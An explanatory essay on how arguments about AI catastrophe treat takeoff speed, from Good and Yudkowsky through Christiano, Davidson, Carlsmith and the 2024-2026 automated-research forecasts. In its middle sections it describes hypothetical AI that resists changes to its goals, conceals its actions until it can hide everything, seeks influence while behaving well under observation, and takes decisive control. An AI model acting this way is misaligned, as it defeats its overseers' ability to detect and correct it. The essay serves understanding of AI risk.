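# Automated AI research and the return of rapid takeoff in arguments about AI risk, 2024 to 2026

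## The classical argument and what it meant by a sudden takeoff

The classical argument for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) holds that a machine able to improve its own design would quickly surpass humanity, and that nobody could then correct it if its goals were wrong. The three people who did most to develop the argument were I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley; and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience.

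Much of the dispute since then has been about speed. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and the classical authors expected it to be sudden. From about 2018, many researchers based their arguments on gradual progress instead. Between 2024 and 2026, others revived the idea of rapid takeoff with a new argument, that AI systems that do AI research could speed up software progress without any new chips. Both changes concern a single premise of the original argument. Some of the other premises depend heavily on it, and some hardly at all.

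### Good's inference and the gap in it

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; later authors usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the argument in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

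Good's conclusion does not follow "unquestionably" from his premise that each machine can design a better one, because the premise does not specify how much better. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 110, which builds one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 120. If each gain is instead a tenth of the current score, Good's premise is still true, but the scores run 100, 110, 121, 133 and grow without limit.

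The assumption that would close the gap is what the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky recast this as an economic question about how much further ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He borrowed the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the number of new neutrons that one neutron produces in a reactor. He said he was not arguing by analogy and used *k* only to sort the possible answers.

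With *k* below 1, the process dies out. If returns are logarithmic, for example, an AI that does 1,000 units of work on itself gains 6.908 units of ability. Adding those to the 1,000 raises the gain only to 6.915, where it stays. With *k* slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. Yudkowsky attributes this view, with some hesitation, to the economist Robin Hanson. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Hanson, debating Yudkowsky in 2008, expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The change would be gradual only in relative terms, since Hanson's own forecast has world output doubling in a month to a year. With *k* far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion.

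Yudkowsky's reactor example also introduces a second quantity, the time each round of the loop takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose this slowly because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether engineers have time to watch the process and shut it down therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the gain per round.

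### What the loop improves

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. Yudkowsky's blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term far more broadly, to include building entirely new systems, cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains soon run out. The broader usage is better because it separates whether the loop exists from how strong it is. By that definition, the loop has existed on a small scale for years (one of Ord's examples is a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks), but this doesn't tell us whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

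An AI system can improve through hardware, meaning more or better chips, or through software, meaning better algorithms and code that get more capability out of existing chips. Ord expresses this as *L* = *C* × *A*, where *L* is the amount of AI labour, *C* the computing power available and *A* the efficiency with which software uses it. Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. New code that halves the computation each one needs raises the number to 2,000 as soon as it is running. New chips could do the same, but somebody has to manufacture them first. Yudkowsky's explosion relies on the AI taking quicker routes, either rewriting its own software or buying or stealing time on existing servers, with chip factories coming later, if at all.

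Yudkowsky's main reason in 2008 for expecting an explosion, rather than a fizzle or a slow burn, was the self-improvement loop itself. He compared it to a bond. An investor who holds a fixed number of bonds and sets the interest aside has a total that grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets exponential growth, d*y*/d*t* = *my*. Human science has compounded too, but scientists have never been able to use its results to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement should either peter out or "go FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it going at a pace humans could follow.

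The bond comparison does not show that takeoff would be sudden. A reader pointed out under the post that *m* can take any value, so the equation fits slow growth, such as compound interest at two per cent, as well as fast growth. Another reader asked how someone who declines to calculate the trajectory can rule out intermediate speeds. Yudkowsky answered that one can judge the size of a keyhole without knowing the path of the thing that must pass through it, and that the speeds humans find manageable are a narrow band among all possible speeds. This is a fair reply if nothing ties the process to human speeds. The same reader thought something did, because humans would do all the early work of improving the AI, perhaps for many years, and the AI would depend on the human economy for some time after that.

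Yudkowsky had another reason to expect a sudden takeoff, one that does not involve self-improvement. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, but only humans build cities. This may mean that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a machine becomes far more powerful once the last component is in place. He called this only a light suggestion.

### The five premises

An intelligence explosion is not yet a catastrophe. To get from one to the other the classical argument needs five premises:

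1. AI passes the human level of ability.
2. The passage from roughly human level to far beyond it is fast or abrupt.
3. One system or project gains a decisive strategic advantage, that is, a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to dominate all others.
4. The goals of the dominant system are likely to be wrong, since intelligence and goals can vary independently and most goals reward gaining power.
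5. Nobody can correct the error afterwards.

If all five are true, a system with the wrong goals settles the future for good.

Premise 4 combines the most claims. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, warned against inferring what an AI will do from what it is able to do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will contain giant cheesecakes. The same caution applies to the claim that a superintelligence will wipe out humanity, so the argument needs a separate account of motive. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives that account in three theses.

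The orthogonality thesis is that a mind of almost any ability could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky argues for it by describing how such a mind could be built. If a system can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, connecting its answers to its motors would produce a very capable agent that pursues paperclips. The complexity of value thesis is that no short instruction, such as "make humans happy", captures what people care about. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals, such as matter, energy and protection against changes to their goals. An AI could therefore harm people without hating them, because they and their possessions are made of useful material.

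These theses show that a capable AI with dangerous goals is possible, and that a small error in specifying the goals might be enough to produce one. They don't show that such an AI is *likely*, which depends on how people build AI. Yudkowsky claimed that it was likely in another blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would put together an AI whose values would drift as it changed itself and then freeze. He also thought that a safe design was achievable, in principle and "in difficult practice". These claims have little to do with the speed of takeoff.

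Premises 3 and 5 depend more on speed. If one AI project is six months behind another and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 40 per cent ahead on whatever scale measures capability. If capability doubles once a month, the leader is 64 times as capable, though that may or may not amount to dominance. Ord likewise argues that when rivals are a few months apart, faster progress widens the gap in capability and makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Speed is not strictly necessary for premise 3. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that a small group of people or AI systems could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she judged this less likely.

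Similar arithmetic applies to correction. Suppose developers need three months to notice a fault in a system's goals, find the cause and retrain the system. If capability doubles every year, the system they correct is about a fifth more capable than the one in which the fault appeared. If it doubles every month, the system is eight times as capable and may already have helped to build its successors. Yudkowsky concluded in general terms that plans that rely on humans reacting to and restraining AI systems are unlikely to work for long, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine what happens next.

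Premise 5 has a second support, which would hold even if takeoff were slow. A paperclip-seeking agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because a version of it with other goals would make fewer paperclips. If such a system is already strong enough to resist its makers, they cannot correct it, however long they have. The speed of takeoff determines whether they are likely to notice the problem while they are still stronger than the system.

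### Three things that people call a fast takeoff

The phrase "fast or abrupt" in premise 2 covers three different patterns. The table shows an imaginary index of AI capability over five years under each pattern.

| Pattern | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jump in capability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| A high but continuous speed | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
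| A sudden rise in the rate of progress | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 80 | 800 |

The jump is a discontinuity in the strict sense, a departure well above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier pace would have produced the same gain. Here the index rises from 4 to 64 in one year, which would have taken four years at the old pace, and then the old pace resumes. The second row has no break of any kind but still ends far above the other two. In the third row capability never jumps, but after year 3 it grows tenfold a year instead of doubling.

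In yearly figures the step from 8 to 80 looks like a jump, but monthly figures would distinguish a jump from a sudden rise in the growth rate. With a sudden rise in the rate, growth would go from about 6 per cent a month to about 21 per cent and stay there, whereas with a jump nearly all of the extra gain could fall within one month.

The classical authors did not always say which pattern they meant. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky calls sharp jumps in intelligence "the dominant probability", and the threshold he describes between chimpanzees and humans would produce a jump. But recursive self-improvement most naturally produces a rise in the rate of progress. So does Bostrom's scenario in *Superintelligence*, as Sammy Martin describes it in the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*. In Bostrom's diagram, progress is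 fairly constant until AI can do every cognitive task that a human can. It then speeds up, and speeds up again at the "crossover", where the AI itself does most of the work of improving it. Martin counts this as a discontinuity because the rate changes abruptly, even though the level of capability need not.

In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two causes of a sudden transition. One is recursive self-improvement. The other is "computing overhang", in which chips keep getting cheaper while nobody has yet written the software for general intelligence. When somebody does, there is already plenty of cheap computing power to run it, so capability could leap on the first day without any AI having improved itself.

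The difference between these patterns matters in practice for premise 5. Martin argues that methods in which a weaker AI supervises a slightly stronger one would probably fail across a jump, because the two systems would be too far apart in capability. If progress were fast but continuous, the small steps would still exist and these methods could work in principle, but they would have to keep pace with the takeoff. A laboratory has about 110 days for each doubling if its systems improve tenfold in a year, and about nine days if they improve tenfold in a month.

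## The case for continuous takeoff and what it took out of the argument

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case against a sudden jump. He agreed that AI would eventually bring explosive growth, but he expected weaker systems to transform the world before anyone built a general intelligence. He rejected the idea that a single project would build one while the world still looked much as it does now, and leave everybody else behind.

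### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If both claims hold, the incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that its predecessors have already changed.

The argument relies heavily on competition. Christiano argued that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect enormous profits for six months. The same reasoning applies to weapons, since a rival who spent less but started earlier could already have a large military advantage.

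Christiano turned this into a test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be unprecedented in modern times, so this takeoff is "slow" only compared with the alternative. He even said that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online three years later. Yudkowsky called the claim about faster progress disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from today, and "sooner" is true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

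Christiano treated recursive self-improvement the same way. He argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, so AI research should speed up slightly, then significantly, then radically. He also expected no jump when AI takes over the last human tasks. He thought humans would by then be adding only modestly to output, so replacing them would not suddenly remove a bottleneck.

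Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans was awkward for him. He replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so an easy change that greatly improved those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems and would make such a change as soon as they found it. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's account of the dispute, compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap from almost nothing to millions when it finally opens one, but a company that cared about profit would have had one from the start.

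Yudkowsky accepted that AI progress might look somewhat different from evolution because developers aim at generality. But he argued that since a fairly small number of genes made humans capable in many new domains at once, there must be designs in which a small addition brings a very large gain. Developers could come across one before less general systems have had time to transform the economy. This limited argument seems right. Christiano's reply weakens the chimpanzee case as evidence for a jump, but it isn't evidence that AI has no such threshold.

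### What history can say about jumps

AI Impacts, the research group behind the measure of discontinuity described earlier, looked for jumps in several dozen technological trends. By 2020 it had found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate on at least one measure. They included the arrival of nuclear weapons, which Christiano also regarded as the biggest exception to his rule, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s far larger than any earlier ship. Large jumps do happen, but they are rare, and probably rarer than in this sample, because the researchers chose many of the trends after somebody had proposed a jump in them.

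A technology can jump on one measure without jumping on the one that matters. The *Great Eastern* was a leap in ship size but did little to the world economy. Christiano's test is about the economy as a whole, where the historical record gives gradualists less support. Also at AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, seems to be one, since output had probably not doubled in the preceding 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 come close. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before, but the case technically fails because an earlier doubling fits within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. So there may be a precedent for output doubling without a slower doubling first, though at a pace thousands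 of times slower than the one at issue.

### Where the 2021 debate stuck

Yudkowsky and his colleagues took a long time to answer *Takeoff Speeds*. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant attributed the delay to their other work and the many parts of their views that needed explaining, rather than to agreement.

Yudkowsky's eventual reply mainly disputed the claim that a slightly worse AI would have only a slightly smaller effect. He accepted that precursors always exist, but argued that a system with 95 per cent of the technology may have far less than 95 per cent of the ability, and that one with 95 per cent of the ability may have almost none of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas did a tenth of its business. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing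 would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Regulation can also limit the impact of greater ability. If scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and approval takes years, an AI that designs one in an hour hardly changes anything.

For this reason Yudkowsky did not expect the economy to give any warning. His main forecast was that world output would grow about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died. Alexander uses an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year to show how smooth progress could produce such a sudden change. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

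On self-improvement, Yudkowsky returned to his analogy of a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. He is right that a small change in design can turn a process that dies out into one that grows, but the growth need not be fast. At 1.001, the total takes about 693 rounds to double, which is more than 170 years if a round is a three-month training run. The dispute was about how quickly the factor could rise well above 1 or the rounds could become shorter.

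Christiano answered that AI should overtake human researchers at about the time it becomes as fast as they are. If a prototype could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first. A system that took a year to double its capability would already be competing with people, so he saw no reason for AI to overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds.

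This argument depends on comparing rates of progress, and Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure them. He asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano suggested measuring how fast the computation needed for a given task falls, or how much results improve at constant spending. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

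They also disagreed about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend that gradualists keep failing to expect. Christiano thought it had brought progress forward by only a few years, and that this is what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He expected AI to attract hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars before it became dangerous, which would make it hard for anyone to pull far ahead. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending rose from 100 billion dollars to a trillion in a single year.

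Christiano and Yudkowsky then tried to find a prediction on which they would bet differently, and mostly failed. For example, Christiano could forecast steadily rising revenue from coding assistants, but Yudkowsky's view was consistent with almost any path for revenue before takeoff. Three months later they found a bet, on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky thought a little more likely than Christiano did. The bet bears on takeoff so indirectly that Alexander, who reported it, admitted he had not worked out the connection.

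This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's position, since a surprising event doesn't support a view that had allowed for nearly any outcome. But it doesn't show that the view is false, and Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Davidson's three-year takeoff

Tom Davidson put numbers on the gradualist view in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run the AI in place of the people who do the work now.

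Davidson's model measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In the model, the length of takeoff depends on how much effective compute has to grow and how fast it grows. His best guess was that it would have to grow by a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible. Part of his evidence was the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models about 300-fold apart in training compute. He guessed that takeoff might require two more improvements of that size, or a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size suggested a much smaller factor, around 100.

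Takeoff speed depends on spending, better chips and better software, and AI contributes to all three. When AI can do half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Output can rise further because the AI systems can do far more of their half than people did, until the human half becomes the bottleneck. Automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, on Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, by at most the cube of that. The range is 2 to 8 for half the tasks and 4 to 64 for three-quarters.

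The table shows how his estimate changed as he added to the model.

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment, in a simple calculation | 8 |
| Growing human investment, with more of the delays and bottlenecks | 12 |
| The same, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| The median when all the uncertain inputs vary | 3 |

Help from AI cuts the time from 12 years to 5, and the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy accounts for part of the final drop to 3. There is a one-in-ten chance that the time is less than about ten months and a one-in-ten chance that it is more than 12 years.

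Davidson expected the next stage to be faster still, with AI going from matching human professionals at every cognitive task to far surpassing humans at nearly all of them in less than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* quotes a rough calculation behind this kind of estimate. If 20,000 good researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If it takes a hundred times as much work by the time human-level AI arrives, because the easy discoveries have gone, that makes four million researcher-years. But a laboratory with enough chips to train such an AI could then run perhaps 100 million copies of it. They would finish the work in weeks, if that many copies can usefully work in parallel and don't spend their time waiting for experiments.

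None of this is evidence against a jump, because Davidson assumed that capability improves continuously with research effort. He also assumed that existing methods would reach human level with enough computation, which leaves out the new paradigm that Yudkowsky's camp had in mind. When Davidson adjusted the results by eye, partly to allow for jumps, his one-in-ten fast case fell from about ten months to about four. The model does show that rapid takeoff doesn't require a jump, since even with continuous improvement AI goes from a fifth of cognitive work to far beyond human ability in about four years.

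Christiano had already said much the same about AI research in the 2021 exchange, where he expected AI to automate the field gradually, "before the end of the world". He imagined a system that made all of AI research twice as fast, then another doubling perhaps six months later, and another three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit into a year. Something would presumably stop the series before then, but no step in it is a discontinuity. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that criticises Christiano's treatment of chimpanzees, argues that his continuous takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano and Davidson both rejected a leap from weak AI to overwhelming AI, but they expected progress in AI research to speed up further progress.

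### Which premises lost support, and the arguments that did without them

The case for continuous takeoff weakened the second of the five classical premises, that AI would pass beyond human level quickly or abruptly, by removing the abruptness but not the speed. It weakened the third premise, that one system or project gains a decisive advantage, even more. If every powerful system has slightly weaker rivals and a huge industry around it, no project is likely to be the only one with a superintelligence. This holds only while growth is moderate, since faster growth widens any lead. The fifth premise, that nobody can correct the error afterwards, also weakened, because faults may show up in weaker systems while people can still fix them. Continuity does not affect the first premise, that AI will pass the human level.

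The fourth premise is that the dominant system's goals are likely to be wrong. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged it separately in a 2020 interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He thought the classical arguments relied too heavily on one AI emerging suddenly into a world like today's. He also objected to moving from the orthogonality thesis, which is about what minds are possible, to a prediction about what engineers will build. Engineers develop abilities and goals together. If a cleaning robot breaks the crockery, its makers have to improve its behaviour before anyone will buy it. The objection is weaker for an AI that behaves well because it knows its makers are watching. Garfinkel concluded that the classical arguments had not established how likely the danger was, not that AI was safe.

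Researchers who expected gradual progress therefore needed other reasons to worry, and Christiano gave some in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Training works best for goals that people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and as such systems run more of society, people could slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they want. Training may also produce systems that seek influence, because seeking influence often helps a system to score well. These systems would behave properly while humans could still check them, but a war or other shock might later cause many of them to fail at once, when society depended on them too much to switch them off. The danger in this story comes from many systems with similar faults, and it doesn't require any one system to leap ahead of the others.

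Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, set out the risk as a chain of six claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true:

- By 2070 people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level (65 per cent).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but are still attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
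- Some deployed systems do seek power in ways that cause great damage (65 per cent).
- The problem grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost control (40 per cent).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

These probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent, an estimate that Carlsmith later raised to more than 10 per cent. He said explicitly that the argument does not require a sudden takeoff or a single dominant system. The speed of progress matters most for the fifth claim, because humans can respond to failures only if they happen early enough. Even then, humans may not respond well, since a developer who delays a flawed but profitable system could lose the market to a competitor who does not.

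## The automated-research argument, premise by premise

Christiano and Davidson expected AI to speed up AI research, but arguments for AI risk based on gradual progress made little use of this. From 2024, several publications made it central. Their automated-research argument is that AI systems doing AI research would sharply accelerate AI progress through software alone, and so raise the risk of catastrophe. Ordinary software improvements are enough if each one sufficiently speeds up the next, so the argument does not need the jump in capability that Christiano had disputed.

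### From one man's essay to a joint paper

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, gave the argument its first large audience in June 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he claimed that once AI could do AI research, a laboratory could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who would do a decade's work in a year or less. He meant work on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation AI needs to reach a given capability. Efficiency had been improving about threefold a year, so a decade's worth of improvement is a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within a year. Allowing for delays, he suggested a tenfold acceleration by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He also wrote that perhaps a few hundred people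 understood what was coming, and Axios repeated the remark to a general readership that month in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

In March 2025, Forethought published a more careful version of the argument, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Davidson had earlier modelled a three-year takeoff. The two asked whether progress would still speed up if AI could do every task in AI research and the stock of chips then stopped growing. They concluded that this is "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes, though they were not confident either way.

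In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional AI company into an intelligence explosion. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supplied the scenario's numbers by estimating how long humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next and how much AI would speed up progress along the way.

| Milestone | Speed of software progress, compared with humans alone | Years humans alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
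|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than the best human coder | 5 times | 4 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| AI better than the best human AI researcher | 25 times | 19 | July 2027 |
| AI vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250 times | 95 | November 2027 |
| AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

Nineteen years of human research takes nine months at 25 times the speed and one month at 250 times, so the short intervals follow almost directly from the speed-ups, which are largely guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Their 80 per cent interval for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

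The starting date was uncertain too. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* gave superhuman coding only a "substantial chance" of arriving by 2027, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In December 2025, the group behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project, published its *AI Futures Model*, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

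In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already doing a growing share of the company's development work. Anthropic considers three futures. It thinks progress is unlikely to stall. It thinks the evidence points towards AI doing most of the work while humans choose the research directions and judge the results. It also finds it plausible, but not inevitable, that AI systems will design their own successors without human help. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for this last possibility, a much narrower sense than Ord's.

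By September 2026 the argument had support well beyond the circle where it began. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They write that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They are more guarded about whether an explosion would follow, but they think preliminary and sometimes mixed evidence suggests it could, and that governments should prepare for it.

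The argument gained authority as its conclusion became weaker. Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion, whereas the joint paper's 22 authors agree only that one is possible. These documents are also not independent, since Eth and Davidson are among the 22 and Clark co-wrote Anthropic's article.

### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term to mean AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This happens in a mathematical model if each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Christiano's example, but it cannot happen in practice because hardware has a maximum speed and researchers must solve some problems one after another.

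Progress can meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose software progress runs at twenty times its present speed for six months and then stops. That would be ten years of progress at the present rate, which is an explosion on the first definition but not on the second. An equation in which capability becomes infinite after 500 years describes an explosion on the second definition, even if progress stays slow for the first 400 years.

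Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. An explosion through software alone requires this, at least for a time, but it is not sufficient because the acceleration may be slow. If the doubling time of software fell from six months to five over a decade without growth in outside inputs, the acceleration would be self-sustaining but few people would notice it.

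The first definition is the one that matters for risk, because people have to cope with the speed of real events. "Intelligence explosion" has that meaning from here on. In a software intelligence explosion, the progress comes from software advances while hardware stays roughly fixed. The definition of an intelligence explosion covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months would qualify, at about twice the present pace, and so would a decade of progress in one month, at 120 times the present pace. Calling an explosion likely is therefore not very informative without a figure for its speed.

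### The seven premises

The argument needs these premises:

- (A) AI will do all or nearly all AI research.
- (B) The automated workforce will be far larger than the human one.
- (C) Software gains will enlarge that workforce fast enough to outrun diminishing returns.
- (D) Limited compute, limited data and slow processes will not stop the loop.
- (E) The loop will run long enough to take AI far past human ability.
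- (F) The gains will reach abilities that matter outside AI research.
- (G) Developers and governments will let it run.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all seven together about 21 per cent. That figure is probably a little too low, because the premises can partly make up for each other. A huge workforce could bring a burst of rapid progress even if diminishing returns soon ended it, and a small workforce would grow into a huge one if returns were strong enough.

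### Whether AI can do all of the research

Aschenbrenner defends premise A mainly by arguing that AI research is an unusually easy job to automate. It needs no robots or biology laboratory. Researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them and interpret the results, and some of the most important advances of the past decade amounted to adding a simple step or fixing a bug. Chan and colleagues add that the field has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have a strong commercial motive to automate it and unmatched data on their own work. These are good reasons to expect AI to do most of the research, but weaker reasons to expect it to do everything.

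The difference is large even in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold but overall software progress only fivefold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide which ones to run. They consider three ways AI might get from coding to research as a whole. They give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder already has the other skills, or very nearly. They give a 55 per cent chance that it lacks them because nobody has trained it on the right tasks, which human engineers could fix in one to fifteen years. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, AI needs a new scientific idea, such as a way to learn from much less data.

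Anthropic says AI still falls short in judgement, meaning the ability to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To people who think judgement is what matters most, it replies that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a reasonable case for faster progress, but it doesn't establish full automation, in which AI can do every task in AI research at least as well and as cheaply as people can. If AI never learns to choose problems, people will still have to, and their pace will limit everything else. Aschenbrenner accepted that the last tenth of the job might be especially hard to automate, but guessed that this would cause a delay of only a couple of years.

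### Counting the automated researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce by dividing the amount of text that a company's computers can generate by the amount that one researcher's work requires. They measure text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day. The workforce is therefore

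10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. If the number of tokens in a researcher-day is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer lies between 2 million and 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands.

Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million rests on a different conversion. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is about a tenth of the later figure. With his conversion, 10^13 tokens a day would support about 200 million researchers, about ten times as many as with the later one.

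That choice also hides the most important assumption, that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than present ones. The benchmark figure measures how much models write while attempting a day's research, whether or not they do it as well as an expert would. Forethought points out that the first AI to match human researchers might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. If each automated researcher needs 1,000 times more compute, 20 million researchers become 20,000. If each needs 10,000 times more, they become 2,000, which is no larger than the human workforce.

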